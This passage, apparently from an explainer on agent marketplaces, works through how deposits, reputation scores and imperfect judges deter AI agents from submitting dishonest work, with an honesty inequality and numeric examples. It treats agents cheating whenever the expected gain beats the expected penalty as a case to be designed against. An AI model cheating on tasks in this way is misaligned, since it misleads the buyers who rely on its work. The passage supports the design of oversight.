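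Deposits still need a judge that rarely rejects honest work. A $1 challenge in TruthMarketTwin always produced the right answer, but Yang and colleagues' platform has only complaints as evidence. Reputation is most useful in markets like Yang's, mainly because it steers customers away from sellers with many complaints. Deposits and checks are the stronger deterrent where buyers can check the work.

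A platform can also combine a deposit with a score and ask only for what the score doesn't cover. An agent stays honest if

d × (deposit + expected loss of future earnings once caught) > G

The agent in the opening example can gain $20 by cheating, and the judge catches 70% of bad work, so cheating is unprofitable only if the agent would lose more than $28.57 when caught. If it expects nine more tasks at $6 extra each, its good score is worth $54 and it needs no deposit. If it expects four more, the score is worth $24 and a deposit of $5 is enough. On its last task, it must deposit about $29. Usually only the owner knows which task is the last, so for valuable tasks it is safer to require the full deposit from every agent, however good its score.
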